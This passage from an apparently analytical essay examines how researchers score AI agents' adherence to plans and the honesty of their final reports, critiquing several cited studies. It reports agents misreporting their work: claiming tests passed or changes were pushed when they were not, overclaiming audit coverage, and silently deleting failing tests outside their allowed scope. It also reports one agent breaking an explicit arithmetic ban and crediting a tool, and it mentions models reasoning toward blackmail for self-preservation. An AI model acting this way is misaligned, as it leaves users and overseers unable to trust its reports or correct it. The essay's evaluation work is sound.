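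| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching before reproduction | Moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four |

Under the standard plan, the link between compliance and success was weak and differed between models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean compliance when solved | Mean compliance when not solved | *p* |
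|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if compliance and success were unrelated. The link is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. Small gaps in average coverage can reflect larger differences in how many runs skipped a phase. Devstral-small's coverage averaged 0.99 in successful runs and 0.95 in failed ones. If every incomplete run missed exactly one phase, 4% of its successful runs and 20% of its failed runs were incomplete.

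Even a significant link between compliance and success doesn't show that following the plan caused the success. A run that breaks off early misses the later phases and also fails to repair the program, so compliance and success would be correlated even if the plan had no influence. Such breakdowns were common with DeepSeek-R1 in some settings. When the plan lacked a reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 tasks, which caused repeated errors until the harness ended the run. Coverage in its failed runs in that setting averaged 0.47. The formula scores such a run as a serious departure from the plan, although the model may never have been able to carry it out.

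For GPT-5 mini, the relation between adherence and success was slightly negative but not statistically significant. The model often skipped reproduction on easy problems, where the fault report usually contained everything needed to find the bug, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Its successful runs had lower adherence scores than its failed runs on easy tasks (0.75 against 0.81), but higher scores on hard tasks (0.83 against 0.68). The researchers interpreted this as the model adapting to the problem's difficulty.

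That may be right, since a test written to locate the fault adds little if the report already pinpoints it. But GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction even when it had no plan, so it may just skip that phase out of habit, and this may happen to do little harm on easy problems. The adherence score and the success rate are the same under either explanation.

Chance also strongly affected which tasks the agents solved. Over three repeats under the standard plan, GPT-5 mini's result changed at least once on 99 of the 500 tasks and DeepSeek-R1's on 213. A single success after an agent departs from the plan is therefore poor evidence that the departure helped. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the tasks with stable results, their main findings held.

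### When the plan is the problem

A compliance score doesn't measure whether the plan is good, so an agent can get full marks for following a bad one. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan did more harm than no plan. Removing only the reproduction phase hurt Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini more than removing the whole plan did. Without a plan, these models tended to write reproduction tests by default. They did so less often when given a plan that went straight from navigation to patching, and they solved fewer tasks partly because they followed the plan more closely.

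The formula even penalised runs that made up for the gap in the plan. When the plan omitted reproduction, writing a reproduction test counted as adding an unplanned phase. Devstral-small's successful runs under this plan had perfect coverage and order, but their fidelity fell to 0.53 and their compliance to 0.80.

The researchers also tested a plan with an unusual order, which told agents to patch the code before writing a reproduction test. Devstral-small still mostly wrote the test first. An agent that writes the test first and also runs some existing tests scores (1 × 3/4 × 4/5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.84, which matches the average for Devstral-small's successful runs. The researchers conclude that agents override a poor order with one that works better for them.

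Testing first is useful because it confirms the bug before anyone edits the code, but that doesn't show the agent tested first for that reason. Devstral-small used the same order with no plan in its prompt, so a learned routine would produce the same result. To credit the model with good judgement, we would want to see it depart from the instructed order when testing first helps and follow that order when it doesn't.

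Without a plan, Devstral-small solved 28 tasks that it hadn't solved under the standard plan, GPT-5 mini 34, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. After the researchers discounted chance variation, 16, 4, 4 and 7 remained, respectively. They read these cases and found a consistent pattern. Under the standard plan, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then repeatedly changed the code to try to make that test pass. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

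The runs with the bad tests resemble missed revisions. Each failed patch was another reason to suspect the test, but the agent kept trusting it. An agent stuck in that loop still navigates, reproduces, patches and validates in the right order, so it gets perfect scores for coverage and order.

Still, skipping the test may not have been the better decision. The researchers suspect contamination, meaning that these problems or their solutions may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the fix doesn't need a test to find it. If that is what happened, the success is weak evidence of how an agent should treat a plan on a problem it has never seen.

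SWE-bench Pro was meant to reduce this worry, because its tasks are less likely to have been in the training data. Compliance there was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching and often never reached validation. However, the sample had only 31 tasks, because the agents solved so few that the researchers kept only those that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. The lower average also doesn't show whether agents adapted usefully to harder problems, lost track of the plan, or had runs that ended too soon.

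Repeating the plan every five steps raised the number of tasks solved, but compliance hardly changed for Devstral-small or GPT-5 mini. Most of the improvement in those two models, and most of any evidence it offers about why agents leave plans, was within the phases, which this score doesn't measure.

Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a "signal rather than a maximized objective". They suggest that a low score could prompt a reminder or a closer look during a run. This seems reasonable, provided someone then examines the run. Their rates of skipping and reordering should not be applied to the leading agents of late 2026, which run on much stronger models than the four they studied. The identical scores of runs A and C, however, don't depend on the model.

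### What annotators agree on

Annotators who labelled 320 actions for Liu and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, which is good evidence that people can tell whether an action is navigation or patching. They were not asked whether a departure was justified, so the score is no evidence about whether they would agree on that.

Agreement falls sharply when the question involves a whole plan. Oota and colleagues had two people judge whether the agent had kept to the structure of its declared plan in 100 ALFWorld trajectories. The two agreed at 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's automatic checker agreed with them at 0.31 and 0.34, which the researchers rightly describe as comparable to the human level. But the human level is low, and the annotators were judging only whether the agent had followed its plan, which is easier than judging whether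 it should have.

The checker is also much stricter than the compliance score. A plan counts as kept only if every step that the software can match to an action occurs in the declared order, though the agent may do other things in between. A household agent that planned to wash a mug, found it clean and skipped that step would fail. When the models received their own plan as text and then acted freely, they passed the check in 12% to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks.

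Oota and colleagues found that agents kept long plans less often than short ones. Part of this drop comes from counting a plan as kept only if the agent keeps every step. If an agent keeps each step with probability *q*, it keeps a whole plan of *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows even if the agent is no less reliable at each step. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the model Gemma-4-26B kept 24.8% of its plans with four or five steps. Taking 4.5 as the typical length, *q* is about 0.73. This value predicts 13% for plans of six or seven steps, and the measured figure was 13.4%.

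On ALFWorld, the same model's pass rate fell from 50% to 5%, where the same arithmetic predicts 36%. Length alone does not explain that drop. The longer plans may have gone with harder tasks, or the agent may have lost track. A falling pass rate is therefore not enough to show that agents drift more as plans get longer.

### The case for strict scoring

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that in fields such as medicine, finance and law, an agent that skips a required check has failed in a way that matters, even if it reaches the right answer. A medical assistant might recommend a sensible treatment on invented grounds, and the doctor would have no way of knowing. The paper proposes that people who know the field write a checklist for each test task, made up of yes-or-no questions about what the agent did. An LLM judge, a language model used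 to score another model's work, reads the whole trajectory and answers the questions. Questions about riskier steps carry more weight.

In one of their tasks, the agent has to find how many points all the Formula One drivers older than 28 scored in a particular race. It must first identify the race, and the 12 questions cover steps such as looking up the season's calendar and using code to add up the points. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but added up the points without running code. It lost only that question, for a plain score of 92 out of 100 and a weighted score of 84. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the wrong answer because it made a mistake about which drivers counted. o3-mini also got the answer wrong and scored 25. It never checked the calendar, made up the next race and pretended to run code.

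An evaluator who looked only at answers would treat the two wrong runs as equal, even though one of them fabricates its steps. Someone choosing an agent for sensitive work would want to know that. The study is small, with 20 tasks and 133 checklist questions, but this point doesn't depend on the numbers.

The penalty for GPT-4.1 is harder to defend. Gritta and colleagues say that it doesn't matter whether the agent needed a calculator, because the step was mandatory. That argument is convincing if someone needs the step itself, such as an auditor who wants a record of every calculation. But if the rule exists only to prevent arithmetic errors, and the agent added five small numbers correctly, the lost points measure very little that a user would care about.

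Legal duties give clearer examples. Under a United States rule called Regulation E, if a bank requires written confirmation of an error that a customer reports by phone, it must tell the customer so and say where to send it. Two agents can file identical disputes while only one of them gives this notice. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on 120 customer-service tasks built around duties of this kind. The agent reached the correct result in 69% of the 840 runs, but only 14% of runs also met the requirements on how to get there, so four in five apparent successes broke at least one rule.

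An LLM judge was the only basis for rejecting 329 of those 466 runs, so the exact share is uncertain. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 runs, but the researchers had used the same runs to refine it. They also note that failing the test is not a legal finding. Still, judging errors at that rate would be far too few to close the gap.

Other studies of customer-service agents had similar findings. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on tau-bench, which simulates airline and retail customers. Between 27% and 78% of the successes that the benchmark reported contained a violation, although many of these violations were false statements to the customer rather than skipped steps. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks with written procedures. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required tool call that the agent never made.

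In all these cases, the result doesn't excuse the omission. The customer was still owed the notice, even if the agent filed the dispute correctly. An agent may be right that the notice is pointless, but it has no authority to waive it.

Holding agents to their plans also seems to help them succeed in some environments and hurt in others. In one of Oota and colleagues' set-ups, software took the model through a fixed plan with no replanning. On SWE-bench Verified, the three models solved 1, 8 and 12 percentage points more tasks this way than when they were given a plan as text. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, two of the three did worse, one of them by 10 points. The set-ups differed in other ways too, since models that received a plan as text could choose among several styles of planning.

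### Required steps and whole plans

The evidence from regulated work supports scoring adherence to required steps, but not to a whole plan. Regulation E requires the notice, but the agent may open the customer's record before or after classifying the error. Most steps in most plans are similarly optional. They are guesses about how to reach the goal, and the agent has no duty to follow a guess that turns out wrong. When a plan contains both required and optional steps, a low overall score could mean that the agent broke the law or that it read two files in a different order.

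Gritta and colleagues accept part of this. They want checklist questions to allow "flexible paths to the answer", which they call a tricky balance to strike. They also advise evaluators to look closely at runs with a correct answer but low compliance. They say the agent may have taken a shortcut, but it may also have found a new way to do the task.

A required step is usually required only under certain conditions. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trajectory doesn't show which obligations applied to the task, so its method begins by determining them. A refund procedure may require an eligibility check before any approval, but an agent that omits the check while handling a different request hasn't missed a required step. The steps that do apply form a partial order, in which some must come before others and the agent can arrange the rest freely.

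The test of ContractEval started with 200 correct runs and introduced one fault at a time, such as a missing step or a wrong branch. LLM judges that saw only the final output had an average detection rate of 0.50. Giving them the trajectory raised it to only 0.57, and the best of these judges still missed 29% of the faults. ContractEval caught every fault when it had an accurate list of the active obligations and an accurate record of what the agent had done. That result was nearly guaranteed, since the faults were differences between the list and the record. In practice, the hard part is producing them, and the results got worse when a language model extracted the record.

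The method determines which obligations apply based on the user's request. But during a long task, an agent can learn things that make a step pointless or create the need for a new one. If the procedure's writer foresaw the discovery, they can include a branch for it. Otherwise the list of obligations stays the same, and an agent that rightly drops a step loses marks.

The wording of a requirement also affects which runs pass. Suppose the user in the repair example requires that there be a test before the patch that fails because of the fault, and that the same test pass after the patch, no matter who wrote it. Run A now passes because the existing test exposed the fault. Runs B and C fail because neither had such a test before the patch. An evaluator can therefore distinguish run A from run C, which was impossible from the compliance score, but only by running the tests and checking what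 they cover.

Run D can still pass, because a patch to the project's own code might work around the fault in the outside library well enough for the test to succeed. A further requirement to patch only the code at fault would catch this. But someone would have to think of that requirement before the run, and the planner in run D had not accounted for the possibility that the fault lay outside the project.

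## What an announced change of plan shows, and what silence shows

In the repair example, the agent takes the same actions in runs A and C but explains its change of plan only in run A. An explanation doesn't by itself show that a revision was good, but an evaluator with thousands of runs to score might treat it as if it did, because finding a sentence is much easier than checking what a test covers.

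### Announcement and warrant

A change of plan is announced if the agent states it at the time. An announced change isn't necessarily warranted, and all four combinations of announced or not and warranted or not can occur at step two of the repair plan, where the agent is supposed to write a failing test.

| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | The agent finds an existing test that exposes the fault, says so and uses it (run A) | The agent finds the same test and uses it without comment |
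| **Unwarranted** | The agent fails several times to write a test, then declares the fault too simple to need one | The agent runs an unrelated test and gives no reason (run C) |

Announcing a change of plan is neither necessary nor sufficient for the change to be warranted. An agent that silently uses the right test has the same reason as the agent in run A, and that reason warrants the change. An evaluator can often confirm the reason from the trajectory, for example by seeing that the agent opened the test and watched it fail. An agent that declares the fault too simple has announced its change clearly, but nothing it found supports the change.

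When someone has approved a plan, changing it silently is unwarranted, because the agent can't get permission without telling anyone. Announcing a change is also different from asking permission to make it. An agent that writes "switching to the existing test" and carries on before anyone can answer has informed the user but doesn't have their agreement.

An announcement is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on how often the agent announces each kind of change. Let *w* be the share of its warranted revisions that it announces, and *u* the share of its unwarranted departures. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given change is warranted become

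after an announcement: prior odds × *w* / *u*

after silence: prior odds × (1 − *w*) / (1 − *u*)

Suppose half of an agent's changes are warranted, and it announces 60% of those (*w*) but only 20% of the others (*u*). An announcement then raises the chance that a change is warranted from 50% to 75%, and silence lowers it to 33%. If developers respond by training the agent to explain every departure, *w* and *u* both approach 1, and an announcement no longer helps distinguish warranted changes from unwarranted ones. None of the studies discussed below measured *w* or *u*, so nobody can yet calculate these probabilities for a real agent.

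Announcements are also useful in ways that don't depend on those rates. A supervisor who sees one in time can object, and a later scorer can check the stated reason. If the agent writes that the existing test covers the fault, the scorer can run the test, whereas a silent agent leaves the scorer to guess which reason to look for. One of the LLM judges described in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether a new plan addresses whatever triggered the replanning. Such a judge has little evidence to use if the agent changes its plan silently or replaces the written plan without explanation, which Codex's `update_plan` tool permits. Even when a stated reason checks out, it may not be why the agent changed its plan, and establishing that takes experiments.

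### When the user finds out

An agent can mention a change of plan when it happens, mention it only in its self-report (the closing account of what it did), or never mention it.

If an agent announces a change of plan immediately, the user can stop the change before other work depends on it. The agent also has to give its reason before it knows how the change will turn out, whereas in a later self-report it can choose whichever reason fits the result. Disclosure in the self-report still lets the user inspect and undo the change. If the agent never mentions the change, the user has to discover it from the files or the log.

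The difference matters less when nobody is watching the agent work. An announcement in the middle of several hundred tool calls gives a later evaluator a dated record, but a user who reads only the last message won't see it. An agent that announces an important change should therefore repeat it in its self-report.

An agent can disclose some departures from its task and leave out others within a single job. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a worked example in which a user asks for a fix to a date-parsing bug. The agent fixes it, reformats the whole file, changes a shared configuration and deletes two failing tests that lay outside the part of the code it was allowed to touch. In its closing summary, the agent reports the fix, the reformatting and the configuration change, but not the deletions. It also says that all tests now pass,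 which is true but misleading because it had deleted two that were failing. The agent did record the deletions in a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change) reading "remove flaky tests", but the user would have had to go looking for it.

Silence can also accompany a missed revision. The agent has no change to announce, so it appears to the user to be doing what it promised. This may partly explain why *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegating work to agents goes wrong for users, counted far more deviations than missed revisions. The agent deviated from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user or told them about, in 763 cases (11.5%). It failed to adapt when circumstances changed in only 35 (0.5%). Missed revisions may really be much rarer, but they are also harder for users to spot, because spotting one requires knowing what the agent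 learned along the way as well as what it planned.

### Three records of one session

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare what agents plan, do and report. It analyses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding-agent sessions recorded while developers worked on their own projects. The collection includes 355,942 tool calls.

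Each session can leave three records. The plan is what the agent said it would do, in prose or in a structured task list. The log is the sequence of tool calls that the harness recorded. The report is the agent's final message. Only the log is independent of the agent's account, so the researchers use it to check the other two.

To compare prose with tool calls, they label every planned step, logged action and reported claim with one of six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK, ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and subagents) and OTHER. A tool call's type depends on the tool's name and command, and a sentence's type depends on its words. A session becomes three sequences of types: a plan *P*, a log *L* and a report *R*. The measures rely on LCS, the length of the longest common subsequence. That subsequence is the longest series of types that occurs in both of the sequences being compared,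 in the same order but with gaps allowed.

Divergence is the share of the plan that the log doesn't contain in order:

Div = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

Omission is the share of logged actions to which no claim in the report refers. Each claim can match at most one action:

Om = 1 − (number of actions matched by a claim) / |*L*|

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

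Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

In an invented session, an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit a function and run the tests, so *P* is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. It reads two files, makes two edits and reads one of the files again, so *L* is READ, READ, WRITE, WRITE, READ. It then reports that it edited the function and ran the tests, so *R* is WRITE, EXECUTE.

- The log contains READ and WRITE in order but no EXECUTE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33.
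- The claim about editing matches one of the five actions and the claim about testing matches none, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.
- The whole report fits inside the plan but only half of it fits inside the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

If the agent had left out the false claim and reported only the edit, repair would have fallen to 0, but omission would still have been 0.8.

Another measure, recoverability, is how well a language model can reconstruct the log from the report alone.

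| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader could recover about a fifth of the log from it. Repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions, meaning that the report resembled the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Going from no divergence to complete divergence was associated with a 0.77 increase in repair, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan. If they are right, self-reports are least reliable about changes of plan in the sessions where the plan changed most.

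### What omission leaves out

Most of the 0.906 omission score comes from how omission is counted rather than from concealment. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even a claim such as "I read all twenty configuration files." A session with those numbers therefore can't score below 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93, even if every claim is accurate, and the observed median of 0.949 is close to that minimum. Recoverability has a similar limit, since a reader who correctly listed four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report is bound to be shorter than a log and say that what matters is how much shorter, but neither score can be used to tell a good summary from an evasive one.

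The researchers add to the problem by using only the agent's last message as its report, while the log covers the whole session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose data include sessions from the same collection, reports a median of five user messages per session with Claude Code, the agent behind 83% of SWE-chat. If an agent reported accurately on each of five requests, it would get credit only for the last report, and everything it disclosed in the first four would count as omitted.

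More important for judging departures from a plan, the omission score counts only actions that the agent took and didn't report. Planned steps that the agent skipped and didn't report also matter for detecting drift, but the score misses them because a skipped step leaves no entry in the log. If an agent admits that it never ran the tests, the admission doesn't improve its score because it doesn't refer to an action.

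Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. According to the paper's abstract, omission did not depend on later correction, which is nearly right for practical purposes. Incomplete reports seem to be normal whether or not the work went well.

### Which plan, and matched how?

The researchers could recover both a log and a plan for only 2,646 of the 5,851 sessions. In the rest, the agent could have changed plans many times without departing from anything it had stated. Rewarding agents for low divergence would therefore discourage them from stating plans.

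When agents did state a plan, they often stated two quite different ones. In 535 sessions with both a task list and a prose plan, the two agreed at an F1 of only 0.275. F1 combines the share of each plan that appears in the other, and is 1 when they match completely. Agents typically wrote the task list early and divided the work the way the user's request did. They wrote the prose plan later, after reading some code, and it covered only the next few steps. An evaluator could easily get different divergence scores for the same actions depending on which plan they used.

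Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the two, and they list this choice as a limitation. If an agent plans to write a test and later says that it will use an existing one instead, the pool contains both the abandoned step and its replacement. The agent can then follow its current plan perfectly and still diverge from the pool. To measure whether an agent follows its revised plan, an evaluator has to keep each version separate and record when it replaced the previous one.

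The extraction step also introduced errors. The researchers checked 171 planned steps that a language model had extracted from 50 passages and found that the agent hadn't stated 33 of them. Some came from plans the agent was describing rather than proposing. A divergence score therefore counts some steps the agent never meant to take as abandoned.

With only six action types, a short plan can easily match a long log by chance. Suppose a log has 59 actions, each equally likely to be any of the six types, and a plan has six steps, the median in the study. A scorer looks through the log for the first planned type, then from there for the second, and so on. Each action has a 1/6 chance of being the type the scorer is looking for at that point, so the scorer finds the whole plan if at least six of the 59 actions match. The probability of that is about 94%, so an agent that ignored its plan completely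 would usually get a perfect score.

Real logs are less evenly mixed, so the opposite error can occur too. If NETWORK actions made up 1% of an agent's work, a log of 59 actions would contain none of them 55% of the time. A plan with one NETWORK step would then show some divergence, while a plan with only READ and WRITE steps would rarely show any. The observed mean of 0.357 is much higher than evenly mixed types would produce by chance, but it could reflect rare types, short logs or long plans as well as real departures. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report no chance baseline. They could get one by scoring each plan against logs of similar length from other sessions, then check how much lower the divergence is with the agent's own log.

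Coarse types can also hide a substitution completely. The repair plan (locate the fault, write a test, patch the code, validate) becomes READ, WRITE, WRITE, EXECUTE. In runs A and C, the agent reads the code, runs an existing test, patches the code, writes a new test and runs it, which gives READ, EXECUTE, WRITE, WRITE, EXECUTE. That sequence contains the whole plan in order, with the new test counted in place of the one the agent skipped, so both runs have a divergence of 0.

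These problems weaken one of the study's more striking results, that divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The researchers take this to mean that leaving a plan carries no penalty. But a noisy measure would tend to hide a real relationship. Divergence also mixes warranted revisions with drift. If warranted revisions reduced the need for correction and drift increased it, the two effects could cancel out.

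### Does the report drift back to the plan?

The link between divergence and repair is the finding most relevant to silent changes, and part of it follows from the formulas. At zero divergence, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, and repair can't be above 0. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude from the negative median repair in the zero-divergence group that these reports track the log, but no report in that group could have had a positive score.

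The same reasoning gives a limit for every session. The log lacks |*P*| × Div of the planned steps, so the report can share at most that many more steps with the plan than with the log. Dividing by the length of the report gives

Rep ≤ (|*P*| / |*R*|) × Div

In the invented session, this limit is (3/2) × (1/3) = 0.5, the same as the repair score that the false claim produced. The highest possible repair score rises with divergence whatever agents write in their reports, so some positive correlation is likely even for reports unrelated to the session. When the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, 95% of the effect remained, but this control doesn't remove the limit.

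Labelling errors could add to the correlation. The rules label planned steps and claims by their wording, but logged actions by the tool used. Suppose they label "sort out the login problem" in the plan and "sorted out the login problem" in the report as OTHER, but label the actual edit as WRITE. The plan then appears to diverge from the log, and the report appears to match the plan instead of the log, even though the agent did what it said. The researchers checked the plan extraction and claim matching by hand, but not this labelling.

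How often repair is positive also depends on how it is defined. It was positive in 38.7% of sessions under the containment version, but in 73.1% under a version that divides by the combined length of the two sequences. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich are right to prefer the containment version. Under the alternative, a four-claim report can score at most 2 × 4/(4 + 59) ≈ 0.13 against a log of 59 actions but up to 0.8 against a six-step plan, so almost any report would seem closer to the plan than to the log.

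Reports may still drift back towards abandoned plans. This would be unsurprising, since the plan is often in the model's context and provides a ready-made outline for a summary. To test this properly, the researchers could pair each plan and log with a report from another session and recompute the correlation as a baseline. Only the amount by which the original correlation exceeds this baseline would be evidence that agents write abandoned plans back into their reports.

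### Claims of steps that never happened

Individual cases are more convincing than the repair index. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. A user who had approved a plan with a testing step would conclude from the first report that the agent had completed that step.

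Checking such claims on a large scale is difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't classify. They then judged 99 of these claims themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had labeled 66 of them as supported, but the researchers found support for only 29 of those 66. They also found support for seven claims that the model had labeled unsupported. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.185, so they draw no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, except to call it a lower bound because the model tended to accept unsupported claims.

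Yang, He and colleagues (2026) got much better results on the same collection in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They labelled 435 reports by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They then gave a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, each report, the work that preceded it and a checklist of common reporting errors. The model found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a general request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same research team produced the checklist and the labels, so agreement might be lower with outside annotators.

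The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report imply that roughly a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful, well below the supposed lower bound of 35.3%. Much of the gap may come from different standards for what counts as support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for an action in the log that supports the claim. Yang and colleagues also accepted claims about the normal consequences of an action. For example, they accepted that a successful installation had created the usual lock file, even though the agent never checked for it. An evaluator measuring how often agents falsely report a completed step first has to decide how much a reader may infer from the log.

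Checking that each reported action took place would catch few of the problems that users complain about. Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent had taken or what those actions had changed, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent had taken every step it reported. It merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the requested change was still missing. Dealing with each such problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages.

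In 20,574 real sessions, Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and 22.6% of these involved inaccurate self-reporting. This is a share of disputes rather than of sessions, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed. In 27.6% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction and reported that it had complied. The share of disputes involving misreporting grew over time, but the growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone. Some of it may come from the growing use of command-line agents, whose disputes involved misreporting more often.

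Agents' admissions of incomplete work or failure seem to be more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent gains little by inventing a failure. An evaluator can usually believe an agent that discloses skipping a step and go on to ask whether skipping was warranted, but still has to check an agent's claim that it completed the step.

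### Admission, silence and false completion

An agent that skips a step may fail to mention it, which leaves the user uninformed, or claim to have done it, which gives the user a false belief. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured the two separately. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report what its review had covered. The files fitted within the models' context windows, and a file counted as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge then compared each report with the list of files the agent had seen.

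| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

If both false claims and silence are counted, Grok-4.6 misled the user in 76% of its incomplete runs and Claude Opus 5 in 59%. Counting only false claims would reverse the order and make Grok-4.6 look far better than Claude Opus 5. Smyth and colleagues built large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

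Skipping a file could be a sensible departure in some of these runs. An agent might search the whole collection for a risky function and find that certain files can't contain it. That would justify skipping those files, but not claiming to have read everything. Evaluators therefore need to score whether a report is honest separately from whether the departure it describes was warranted.

Agents that admitted gaps in their coverage missed 77% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed full coverage and 32% for agents that covered every file. Disclosure therefore didn't mean better work, but users who were told about a gap at least knew that someone needed to look again.

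A false account can also make an answer that broke a rule look compliant. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, examines a currency-conversion agent from an official Google and Kaggle tutorial. Its instructions forbid it to do arithmetic itself and require it to use a separate calculation tool. In the runs studied, the agent called the tool but got no number back. In 16 of 20 runs, Gemini 3 then gave a final amount that no tool had produced. None of the rule-breaking runs included a warning that something had gone wrong, and in some the agent credited the result to the calculation tool.

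The tool's failure was a real reason to change course, and the agent could have stopped and reported it. The instructions told the agent to stop when a tool returned an error, whereas this one had reported success without a result. That ambiguity might excuse uncertainty about when to stop, but the ban on arithmetic was explicit and the agent had no authority to waive it. Checking the tool calls would have missed the violations, because the agent had called the required tool. The post's author detected them by looking for numbers in the answer that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output.

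## Finding out why an agent left its plan

An agent can give a good reason for changing its plan even though something else caused the change. In run A, for example, habit might have led the agent to skip writing a test, and it might then have cited the existing test as its reason. To judge a revision, an evaluator therefore has to find the operative reason, the one that caused the change.

### How far to trust written reasoning

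Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so this text (the chain of thought) is an obvious place to look for why an agent left its plan. To test whether the text gives the real reasons, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Something in an agent's context could likewise change its plan without appearing in its explanation.

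Models also write down reasons that have almost no effect on what they do. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where they could resort to blackmail. Their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". For each model, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence onwards. Models tend to repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, so the researchers looked at the continuations in which it never came back. Without the sentences about survival, the models made nearly the same choices. Sentences about how to carry out the blackmail had more effect. Self-preservation could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text, but a reader who accepted the stated motive would have greatly overestimated the effect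 of those sentences.

The timing of a decision can also cast doubt on an explanation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. In 753 decisions, the model also announced a choice in its reasoning. In all but one of these, the forced choice had stopped changing before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The text in between came too late to have produced the choice. But the forced choice changed six times on average before it settled, so the earlier reasoning may well have mattered.

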